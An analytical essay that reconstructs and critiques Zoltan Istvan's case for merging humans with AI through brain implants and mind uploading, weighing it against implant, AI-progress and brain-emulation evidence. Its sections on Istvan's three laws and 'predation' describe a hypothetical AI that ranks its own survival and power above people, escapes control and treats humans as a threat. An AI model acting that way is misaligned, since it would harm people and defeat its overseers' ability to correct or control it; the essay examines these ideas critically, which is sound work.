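# Zoltan Istvan's argument that humans must merge with AI to survive superintelligence

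## Who Zoltan Istvan is and why he thinks superintelligence is a threat

Zoltan Istvan (born Zoltan Istvan Gyurko in Los Angeles in 1973) is an American writer, political candidate and advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. He studied philosophy and religion at Columbia University, worked as a reporter for the National Geographic Channel and published a novel, *The Transhumanist Wager*, in 2013. He founded the Transhumanist Party and ran as its candidate for US president in 2016, though he was not on the ballot in any state. He ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018, sought the Republican nomination for president in 2020, and ran for governor again as a Democrat, ending that campaign before the June 2026 primary. Between campaigns he returned to university, and *Death is a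 malfunction of the human experience*, a profile of him by the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, lists a master's degree in practical ethics from Oxford.

His interest in AI grew out of an earlier interest in avoiding death. Early in 2026 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, that he became a transhumanist at Columbia after reading about cryonics, which involves freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Years later, while reporting from Vietnam, he nearly stepped on a landmine, and he began the novel when he got home. Its hero, Jethro Knights, will do anything to stay alive. The wager of the title is roughly that anyone who loves life should want as much of it as possible, and since nobody knows whether anything follows death and doing nothing ends in death, the sensible bet is to work on defeating death through science.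 Danaylov (2013), in *Zoltan Istvan*, recommended the book as a guide to the dangerous decades ahead but disliked much of its second half and found the plot, a lone hero against an evil government, simplistic. Istvan does not speak for transhumanists in general. During the 2016 campaign, Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton* quoted a commentator who thought that many key transhumanist thinkers had disowned him.

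Istvan often writes about superintelligence and the singularity. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The singularity usually means a point after which intelligence grows too fast for unaided humans to follow, but writers differ on whose intelligence grows. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea in the 1990s, meant the machine's. In an April 2015 column, Istvan defined the singularity as the point where a working human mind increases its own intelligence exponentially by physically merging with technology. By that definition, an AI that far surpassed all humans would not have produced a singularity, because no human mind would have grown with it.

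Istvan uses "merging" to mean any joining of human minds to machines, from brain-computer interfaces to uploading. A brain-computer interface is a device that lets a brain and a computer exchange information by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Istvan and Elon Musk both use the popular name "neural lace" for a future implant that would link the brain closely to computers. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying or transferring a person's mind into a computer.

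### The argument in five premises

Istvan made his case piece by piece, over a decade of columns and interviews. The numbered version below is a reconstruction and is not in his own words.

1. Superintelligence is coming within decades.
2. It may not share human morality, and it could harm people or displace them.
3. Rivalry between nations prevents a halt.
4. Unaided humans cannot keep pace with a superintelligence.
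5. Merging with machines would let people keep pace, and would preserve what matters in them.

So people must merge with machines.

The argument depends on premise 3 because, if governments could agree not to build a superintelligence, the first two premises would be a reason to stop, and nobody would need an implant. It also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the technology for merging arrives in time. Istvan gave the last step of the argument in The Medical Futurist's interview *The Jesus Singularity And The End of Sex As We Know It?*, where he said that if people are going to build an AI far smarter than themselves, they must be directly connected to it so that their humanity and culture pass into it. He acknowledged in the same answer that nobody had yet shown that a brain implant can let a person think with an AI in real time.

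Istvan's second reason for wanting to merge has nothing to do with AI. An entry in *Zoltan Istvan*, VICE's index of his columns, describes biology as frail, terminal and in need of an upgrade. Someone who believes that would want to become a machine even if every AI were harmless. Istvan therefore first reached his conclusion for a reason other than the danger of AI, though this does not make the argument from danger wrong.

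### How soon

In a March 2015 column for Motherboard, VICE's technology site, Zoltan Istvan wrote, citing unnamed experts, that superintelligence was 10 to 20 years away, which meant between 2025 and 2035. His campaign made bolder predictions on its website in 2025, saying that AI would surpass human intelligence "later this year" and that robots would replace half of California's workers by 2030. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might cause massive disruption in three to eight years.

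Istvan bases part of his case on a party he attended at a mansion in San Francisco, where, he told Shapira, about eighty AI specialists discussed whether AI might be a worthy successor to humanity. He said that nobody he spoke to there expected superintelligence to take longer than three to five years, half of them thought AI had already reached human-level generality, and at least four were building bunkers or buying islands. He was depressed for two weeks afterwards. His account is interesting as a sign of what some engineers privately expect, but people who choose to attend a party on that topic are not a fair sample of the field.

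Measurements of the models themselves are a better guide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So the campaign's forecast for 2025 was wrong, at least if it meant human-level intelligence on every kind of task. But the models are improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that within six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. "Within decades" was a bold claim in 2015, but it now looks like the safest of the five premises, and Istvan's original window has nine years left.

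### A machine that puts itself first

Istvan set out his view of machine morality in a 2014 essay, "The Three Laws of Transhumanism and Artificial Intelligence". The laws come from his novel, and *Relational Transhumanism* (Redding, 2014) quotes them in full. The first requires a transhumanist to safeguard his or her own existence above all else. The second requires a transhumanist to strive for omnipotence as fast as possible, unless this conflicts with the first law. The third requires a transhumanist to safeguard value in the universe, unless this conflicts with either of the first two.

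Istvan's laws resemble Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in form, but with the order of priority reversed. Asimov's robots must protect humans first, obey them second and preserve themselves last. Istvan's transhumanists put themselves first, and other people appear only in the third law, and only if they count as part of the "value" in the universe. According to Redding, Istvan meant the laws both as the ethics a transhumanist should follow and as the ethics an artificial intelligence will embrace.

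Istvan's laws are alarming if read as a forecast about AI. A machine that ranked its aims this way would look after people only when doing so didn't reduce its own safety or power. In the same essay, Istvan doubted that programmers could give a machine human values that would last over the long run. His Motherboard column describes an AI that learns to upgrade itself and to rewrite the world's best code. Such a machine would be able to discard the values its makers had installed, but it wouldn't necessarily have a motive to. The laws would give it a motive only if it had already adopted them.

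Redding, a Christian transhumanist, thought the laws were fundamentally mistaken because they make selfishness the highest value. In Redding's view, living things exist in a web of interactions, and anything that tries to cut itself off from that web comes to disaster. Redding also thought that a being that relied on nobody would be less creative than one that needed others, because new and resilient ideas tend to come from combining unlike things. Redding's examples include Lennon and McCartney, and sexual reproduction.

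Redding's argument works well as an objection to the laws as advice, because people who pursue omnipotence at everyone else's expense tend to make enemies and lose the help that made them capable. It is less reassuring as a prediction about AI. Redding's evidence is that no organism in 3.6 billion years of life has been able to do everything for itself, but a superintelligence might come much closer, or might find the variety it needed in copies and variants of itself. Even if it depended on humans, it might not treat them well, just as farmers depend on their cattle and still slaughter them. The argument gives people reason to feel safe only if a superintelligence would keep needing humans in particular, on terms they would accept.

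By 2026 Istvan was calling the danger predation. He told Shapira that he had studied the concept at Oxford, where he learned it as the idea that all creatures are in some sense predators competing with one another. He thinks an AI will probably take an interest in resources, its own survival and power. It will then see humans as a threat, and humans will lose because they will be weaker. He compared building a superintelligence to inviting aliens more powerful than ourselves to Earth, which nobody would do however exciting it seemed.

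Istvan expects self-preservation and the pursuit of power to make an AI deadly, and these are the same traits he recommended to transhumanists in 2014 in the first two laws. He seems never to have doubted that a powerful mind would behave this way, but he first imagined having such a mind and later imagined being threatened by one.

The first step of Istvan's argument is the weak one, because animals evolved to compete for food and safety, and nobody has to build an AI that way. Another version of the argument, usually called instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on comparing AI to a predator. It holds that a machine can pursue any final goal better if it continues to exist and has more resources, so many different goals would lead it to protect itself and acquire resources. This supports most of Istvan's argument, but leaves open how strong the tendency would be in a real system and whether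 training could suppress it.

Istvan puts the chance that AI wipes out most of humanity at 50%, probably in less than a decade. The number deserves some suspicion. He told Shapira that he can't know which way things will go and so can't place himself in either camp, but not knowing gives 50% only if there are two outcomes and both are treated as equally likely. Istvan went on to split the good outcome into three: the AI leaves and ignores us, it is useful to us, or we merge with it. If all four outcomes are treated as equally likely, the chance of catastrophe falls to 25%. Premise 2 would still hold at a much lower chance, because the premise is only that a superintelligence *may* do harm.

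### The AI Imperative

Istvan thinks nations will build superintelligence despite the danger he sees in it. His reason is a three-step argument he calls the AI Imperative, which he set out in his March 2015 Motherboard column while running for president. First, experts think a superintelligent AI is likely possible, and with enough resources someone could develop it in 10 to 20 years. Second, assuming people can control it, whoever launches it first will probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because its owners can program it to undermine and control all the others or to stop others from being developed. Third, the government that launches and controls one first will almost certainly become the most powerful in the world.

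He then asked his readers to imagine North Korea, Iran or Russia developing such an AI first and telling it to break American codes, hack the computers that control nuclear warheads or shut down another continent's power grids. He preferred that the AI belong only to America, which would share the non-military benefits. He wrote that the world has four ways to proceed.

| Option | Istvan's verdict in 2015 | His reason |
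|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban, on the model of chemical weapons | Rejects it | Companies and the public want the benefits, and someone always develops a profitable technology in the end, openly or in secret |
| Being first | Expects it | America's military will spend whatever it takes, whichever party governs |
| International consortium | Rejects it | Nuclear proliferation shows that states will not share military power as they share a space station |
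| World government, which then builds the AI | Postpones it | Perhaps inevitable in the long run, and attractive, but 10 to 20 years is too short for nations to give up their pride |

Istvan's case against a ban is weak. He wrote that stopping the development of technology "has never really worked", but he used chemical weapons as his comparison, and nearly every state has renounced those by treaty. Some governments have cheated, and Syria used such weapons in its civil war, but the ban has kept them out of most arsenals. His argument about incentives is stronger, because advanced AI has many more peaceful customers than nerve gas. A decade later he also worried that, even under regulation, individual programmers could release autonomous AIs for fun, for profit or as terrorism, according to a January 2025 Newsweek article quoted in OnTheIssues' *Zoltan Istvan on Technology*. Despite these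 objections, he has since called for a halt to superintelligence.

Istvan described the Imperative as "tautological in nature", but none of its three steps is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. How soon someone could build a superintelligence and whether the first one could suppress the rest are both empirical questions. The third step comes closest, since a government that permanently controlled the most powerful technology on Earth would be the most powerful government almost by definition. But that step depends entirely on step 2, and it assumes that a government will control the superintelligence, which might instead belong to a company or to nobody.

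Istvan's clause about control came only months after he had doubted that human values would last in a machine. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because a person can control something that doesn't share his or her values, as a jailer controls a prisoner. But they are hard to hold together when the machine is by definition far cleverer than the people controlling it. Another title in the VICE index, "We Must Destroy Nukes Before an Artificial Intelligence Learns to Use Them", suggests that he did not always take control for granted.

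If a rival is certain to go ahead, a government has a reason to race to build superintelligence even if whoever builds it first is unlikely to keep control of it. If the machine escapes, everyone loses, whichever country built it. If the builder keeps control, the builder wins, so the government does better by racing than by standing aside. This reasoning holds unless the government's own haste makes losing control more likely.

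Racing looks much worse, however, when compared with a halt that every side observes. Such a halt would avoid the entire 1 − *p* risk, and if that risk is anywhere near Istvan's 50%, even the likely winner would be far better off halting. His doubts about control therefore don't undermine his prediction, but they remove most of the reason to welcome it. He seems to have come to agree. In 2026 he told Shapira that if America stopped, China would get there first, and he called the contest a "terrible AI race" to the bottom.

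In 2015 Istvan was less careful to distinguish predicting an arms race from recommending one. His March column presents the Imperative as showing that an arms race is likely. In April he restated it as the claim that nations "should do all they can to develop artificial intelligence", because the first to succeed will probably rule the world indefinitely. A race can start simply because leaders believe in that prize and distrust one another, even if they are wrong about the prize. The advice is good only if the prize is real and the winner can keep control of the machine. Premise 3 needs only the prediction, and adding the advice weakens it.

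### Would the first stay first?

In the column, Istvan correctly predicted an AI race, but so far he has been wrong about who would be running it. He told readers to forget about a company or university creating superintelligence, and guessed that the American military would spend trillions of dollars on AI over the following ten years. The leading models of 2026 come from private companies, and spending on that scale would have taken a large share of a defence budget that stayed below a trillion dollars a year.

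The claim of a permanent lead is harder to test. Istvan compared superintelligence to the atomic bomb and asked readers to imagine that the bomb's first owner could also limit who else built one. The United States had the bomb first, in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Being first did not secure the American lead, so his claim depends on the first superintelligence being able to sabotage its rivals.

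This has not happened among current AI systems. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that at one point in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was ahead on software engineering. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model shared first place, with Google's best close behind. In November, Hong reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top. Other tests from that month ranked the two differently. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.2 first in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*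 (2026), put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

These companies are all American, so a tie between them is weak evidence of whether one country can stay ahead. The gap between their models and those anyone can download is better evidence. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best downloadable models matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity, the skill an AI would need most to sabotage its rivals.

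None of this refutes step 2, which is about superintelligence, because these models fall short of it. Istvan could reply that a lead of a few months becomes permanent once a machine can improve itself quickly enough, and in his column he imagines the balance of world politics changing in weeks or even days. Whether that reply works depends on how long it takes to get from today's models to superintelligence. A six-month lead is enormous if it takes days. But if it takes years, with each advance leaking or being copied along the way, several rivals will probably get there at about the same time, and none will be able to switch the others off.

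## Brain implants as a way to keep pace with AI

If nobody can stop the race to build a superintelligence, people who want to keep up with one will have to change themselves. The first change Istvan proposed was a brain implant. He argued for one in three texts from the late 2010s, each time for a different purpose.

### Three jobs for one implant

In a May 2017 article for WIRED UK, Istvan worried about employment. He advised, "If you can't beat a machine, become one," and expected a neural lace to arrive within five to ten years and keep workers competitive with machines.

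By April 2018, Istvan was worried about survival. In *Becoming Transhuman*, a Cato Unbound essay about rights for robots, he wrote that robots and genetically altered people would surpass ordinary humans within his daughters' lifetimes and probably within his own. He argued that the masses could only "survive and thrive" by merging with the technology. For him, going "full cyborg" included gene editing as well as implants. He also predicted that a robot as smart as a person would probably be many times smarter a year later.

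In an interview with The Medical Futurist, from 2019 or earlier, Istvan said he wanted a brain implant to carry human culture into a superintelligence. He left open whether this would work and whether the AI would stay the way people wanted. He also said he would prefer rules under which governments never let AI become smarter than humans, so the implant was already his second choice.

Helping people win work is the easiest of these tasks for an implant. An accountant who could consult an AI by thought might finish more tax returns than one who had to type, and so keep her clients, even if she were far less intelligent than the AI. But she would lose this advantage once other accountants had implants too. And if the AI could prepare the returns alone, her clients would have no reason to pay her.

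An implant would have to do far more to match the AI's intelligence. It would have to improve the accountant's own reasoning, and keep improving it as fast as the machine's improves. If Istvan's forecast in Cato Unbound is right, an implant that made her the AI's equal this year would leave her far behind next year.

Even if an implant made a person as clever as an AI, the AI wouldn't necessarily share her values, since two equally clever people can want opposite things. She could send it every thought she had, and it might use them only as information about her, as an advertiser would. For it to adopt her values, its designers would have to build it so that her brain signals shaped its goals. Developers already try to shape an AI's goals through training, which requires no surgery, and Istvan doesn't explain what brain signals would add.

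### What an implant does

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, put its first implant into a person, Noland Arbaugh, on 28 January 2024. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down. According to Vance in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Neuralink says the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and a chip processes the signals and sends them wirelessly to an app.

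The app then has to learn from examples what the user is trying to do. The user attempts or imagines a movement the researchers ask for, and the app records the accompanying brain activity. After enough repetitions, it can guess the movement from the activity alone. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reviews an experiment in which a paralysed man imagined writing with a pen and the software recognised each letter.

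So far, information has travelled only out of the brain, to move a cursor, produce text or control a robotic arm. Arbaugh's implant lets him work a computer, but he still has to look at the screen to see the reply, though Vance writes of him having AI "fused right into his brain".

Sending information into the brain means stimulating neurons with electricity. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that Neuralink was ready to test its Blindsight device, which stimulates the visual cortex of blind people and should at first give them vision about as sharp as early Atari graphics. The company still lists that trial as upcoming. Even vision this coarse would matter greatly to a blind person, but Istvan's argument depends on an implant that can deliver ideas.

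### Where the limit lies

Even if engineers perfected all of this and made the link instant, the brain would still think at its old speed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated how quickly people process information in tasks as different as typing, perceiving and remembering. The typical rate was about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The measure counts only what changes the outcome, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because the preceding letters make each one fairly predictable, so a very fast typist who types ten letters a second produces about 10 bits per second.

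More electrodes don't obviously raise this figure. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, explains Zheng and Meister's idea by dividing the brain into an "outer brain", which handles large volumes of sensory and motor signals, and an "inner brain", which reduces them to the few bits that matter for the task. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's own device passed 200 bits per second on a benchmark run before its human trials. That number measures how much the hardware can carry, so it doesn't mean that a person could make decisions twenty times faster. Paradromics puts the requirement for coordinating the body's joints at 465 bits per second, so the extra capacity would be useful for making a paralysed person's robotic arm move naturally, but the person would still take as long as before to decide what to pick up.

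Istvan could answer that these limits belong to the unaided brain, and that a good enough implant would do some of the reasoning itself. Perhaps it would, but then the machine is doing the thinking, and the human part might contribute only a goal and a final yes or no. That can be enough for control in ordinary life. A client can direct a lawyer who knows far more law because the client can see who won the case and can hire someone else next time. Somebody connected to a superintelligence might be unable to tell whether its plan served her, and a faster connection would deliver the plan sooner without helping her judge it.

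Software already supplies some of the text that people write through brain implants. In the handwriting experiment, accuracy was 94% from the brain signals and over 99% after autocorrection, which filled in letters that the signals had left unclear. This is rarely a problem in a text message, because the writer can see and delete a wrong word. OpenAI, in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals. The more such an AI fills in, the harder it becomes to tell which intentions came from the user.

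### Implants in 2026

Companies are still testing implants as medical devices. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North, and more than 30 by November. Its implant remains unapproved, but Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had let the company begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a firm needs before it can ask to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

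Synchron, another competitor, threads its device into the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron had raised $200 million, partly to pay for its own pivotal trial.

Merge Labs comes closest to Istvan's goal. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and it wants to do so without surgery. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it in a personal capacity. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* described the company as still in an early research phase, so there are no performance results to report.

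*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes the best results so far, from a man with ALS. Over nearly two years, he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept his full-time job. Arbaugh has also found work through his implant, according to Neuralink's *Clinical Trials*. Both cases support Istvan's claim that implants can help people earn a living, but in each the implant made up for an ability lost to disease or injury, and neither man had to outperform a machine.

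In 2017, Istvan predicted that brain implants would improve and that ordinary workers would have them between May 2022 and May 2027. The prediction about workers was the new part, since paralysed people were already typing through implants. The technology has improved, but none of the trials Neuralink lists is for healthy people, and with five months left, his prediction about workers is almost certainly wrong.

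### Two rates of progress

Istvan's argument works only if implants improve fast enough to keep pace with AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tracked AI progress for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They measured each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

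Cursor-control tests provide the longest series of comparable results for brain implants. In the usual test, people select target squares on a grid. With *N* squares, each correct choice earns log₂(*N* − 1) bits and each wrong one cancels a correct one. On a 30-by-30 grid, 10 bits per second is therefore about one correct choice per second after subtracting errors.

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives the scores of three volunteers in a 2017 trial as 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached 4.6 in his first research session and later 8.0, as Neuralink (2024) reported. By January 2026 another participant had passed 10, slightly above the 8 to 10 that Tesla North gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. The top score thus rose by a factor of 2.7 in nine years, doubling about every six years. Musk predicted in 2024 that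 scores would soon beat the record by orders of magnitude, but so far they have risen only from 8 to slightly above 10.

Text entry has improved faster. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reported that the 2017 volunteers typed up to about 8 words a minute by steering a cursor. The man who imagined handwriting reached 18. Researchers then switched to decoding attempted speech, and in 2023 one team reported 62 words a minute in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* while another reported 78. Speeds rose nearly tenfold in six years, about as much as AI time horizons now grow in one. A July 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, still gave 78 as the record.

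A time horizon measures how much work a machine can do, while words per minute measure how quickly a person can communicate. Comparing them shows how fast each is improving, but not when the gap will close. The comparison is also a little unfair to the implants, because their designers are trying to restore normal communication. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and a patient who reached that speed would have little use for ten times more. The progress of medical implants is impressive, but it gives little support to premise 5 because the engineers are approaching the speed of an ordinary human, which Istvan thinks is too slow.

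### Horgan's objections and the case for merging

The science writer John Horgan attacked the idea of enhancing people with brain implants in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*. He was responding to the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had called for a "crash program" in brain technology so that people could keep up with AI, but Horgan's objections apply equally to Istvan. His main objection is that nobody has solved the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perceptions, memories and decisions. Koch himself had told him that hearing and smell use different codes and that there might be no universal principle behind them.

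Engineers have since got further without the code than Horgan's article would suggest. The 2023 speech system got about 24% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The system used by the man with ALS had a vocabulary of the same size and got less than 1% wrong in formal tests. Researchers managed this because they could show a participant a sentence on a screen, ask them to say it, and match the signals to the known words. They can't do the same with a half-formed plan, because they can't show someone a plan and ask them to have exactly that thought.

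So Horgan's objection still holds for the kind of implant Istvan needs. A researcher quoted in Built In's *What Is Neuralink* imagined sensing every neuron in the brain at once, asked what anyone would do with the data, and answered "We don't know". Current devices sense far less. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes can capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is plenty for moving a cursor but too little for capturing thoughts spread across the whole brain. Aleph is developing a rival technology and has a reason to stress the limits of electrodes, but if anything its figure overstates what they can capture, since 0.001% of 80 billion neurons is 800,000, or 800 per electrode.

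Horgan also warned that criminals or governments could hack into implants. Someone who hacked one of today's devices might spy on what its owner typed or misdirect the cursor. Merging requires implants that can write ideas into the brain, and losing control of one of those would be far more dangerous. Istvan himself later feared that an AI might get into people's brains through their implants.

Musk defends merging by arguing that it has already begun. He told Axios in 2018 that phones and computers form a "tertiary layer" on people's minds. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he describes Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. He thought it would take about a decade. He is right that the step from phone to implant is smaller than it sounds, but phones have not made their billions of users as intelligent as the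 systems they can reach through them. An implant also would not break a monopoly if people used it to rent an AI from the same few companies.

Strad, a recent graduate working in technology, makes a better case in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about "the merge". Strad expects people to merge with AI gradually. If they do, a superintelligence may never appear as a separate being with its own aims, because its aims will have developed in connection with human ones. Strad thinks this might tie an AI to human values more firmly than programming them in, but leaves open whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

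Istvan's own third premise undermines this hope. Gradual merging keeps humans involved only if merged systems can compete with AI that has no human in it. If the human part works at 10 bits per second, a company or an army that removes it will move faster than one that keeps it, and Istvan expects rivals to take any such advantage. The race that is supposed to make merging necessary would therefore also put those who merged at a disadvantage, unless they could speed up the biological part too, which uploading might do but an implant can't.

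## Uploading minds, and who would be allowed to do it

Uploading would get rid of the slow biological brain that an implant leaves in place. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thought that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will probably have to give up biology entirely in the long run. They could replace the brain part by part, or scan it and run the result on a computer. Istvan took a similar view in his April 2015 column, writing that a singularity needs both a superintelligence and a way for humans to merge with it, and that with both it is probably inevitable. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that people might be able to upload their whole consciousness within 25 years. Istvan thought it might take only 15 to 20 years, so between 2030 and 2035.

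Istvan went further when he spoke to Clarke in *Death Is Not Inevitable*, probably in 2023, while he was studying at Oxford. He was "quite sure" that in 100 years there would be no biological humans, except perhaps a few kept on Earth for preservation. He said people who refused to upload might live longer than we do but would contribute nothing important. Compared with uploaded people, he said, they would be more like an amoeba next to a human than a chimpanzee next to a human.

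### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record a living animal's brain activity. After the animal dies, they map the brain's wiring. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, researchers build a computer model with the same wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. They need the recordings because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly or how fast each neuron responds.

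Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same causes are at work inside it. Their example of a model that doesn't qualify is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

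The table combines their figures with the latest count for the fruit fly, from Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
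| Fruit fly | About 166,000, with nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Even the human sample is mostly unfinished. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

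When Istvan made his forecast, the worm was the only one of these animals with a complete map. Eleven years later, there was also a fly map, with about 550 times as many neurons, but a human brain has about 520,000 times as many as the fly map. At the same exponential rate, a complete human map would arrive around 2049. That is a crude projection from two data points, but it is roughly consistent with the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

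The microscopes are a large part of the problem. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to photograph one mouse brain. A human brain is at least 1,000 times larger, so photographing one would take at least 100,000 microscope-years. Correcting the mouse map by hand would have cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, though AI has since cut that cost sharply.

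Recording neural activity may be harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, whereas the structure of a dead brain can be imaged slowly. Engineers would therefore have to infer how a person's neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned from smaller animals. Wherever those rules were too coarse, the model would behave like a typical brain instead of that person's. A scientist studying memory might not mind, but it would matter a great deal to someone hoping to wake up as the model.

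In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result, in which it connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands back. The model largely leaves out hormones, internal states such as hunger, and learning, so a person emulated this way would be unable to form new memories.

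The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the virtual body could already walk and groom. A short script that made it groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the point with an experiment. Brunton's team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

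The period Istvan forecasts, 2030 to 2035, begins in just over three years, and nobody has yet uploaded a fly. The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) says that models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. It puts a human model "a decade or more" away, at a cost of over $10 billion. Istvan's forecast is very unlikely to come true unless AI speeds up the work enormously.

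AI might make uploading possible. It already traces neurons, and a superintelligence could presumably design better microscopes and models. But people would then have to face the superintelligence with ordinary brains while it worked out how to upload them. A hostile one would have no reason to help, and if it was friendly enough to help, people would have much less need to merge with it for protection. Uploading can protect people from a dangerous superintelligence only if uploading comes first, and on present evidence AI is improving much faster.

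### Copying and survival

Istvan noted in 2015 that uploading might leave two of everyone, one biological and one digital. He wondered whether they could talk to each other, and whether the law would force people to freeze or eliminate their biological selves. He left the matter to governments. They could decide which of the two owns the house, but legislation wouldn't settle whether eliminating the biological self means that someone has died.

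In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour, and he pays a company to scan his brain and load the result into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but finds himself still in the scanner and still ill. Under the contract he signed, the android gets his name and property, and he must live out his days on the moon. Both of them remember climbing into the scanner and think they are Jake.

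Schneider uses this case to argue against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of mental processing and survives wherever that pattern continues. Kurzweil compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years although the water changes constantly. If patternism is true, the man and the android are both Jake. But one is dying and the other isn't, so they are two people, and having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider suggests a further condition, that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner does, so a patternist who accepts this condition has to admit that the scan didn't save Jake.

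Today's scanning methods would have killed Jake first, so he would not have been alive to object. But whether the android is Jake should not depend on what somebody does to a different body, and if it isn't Jake while he is alive, it's hard to see how killing him could turn it into him.

One reply comes from people who think memories and character make us who we are. Both men have Jake's memories, so these people can't pick out one of them as Jake. But they can follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is that someone goes on having your memories, intentions and affections, even if that person isn't you. This can happen twice, so on Parfit's view the scan gave Jake almost everything he had reason to want. That may comfort someone who mainly wants to see a project finished, but it suits Istvan less well, because he started from the wish not to die and told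 Clarke that people want to preserve "that sense of me, that sense of I".

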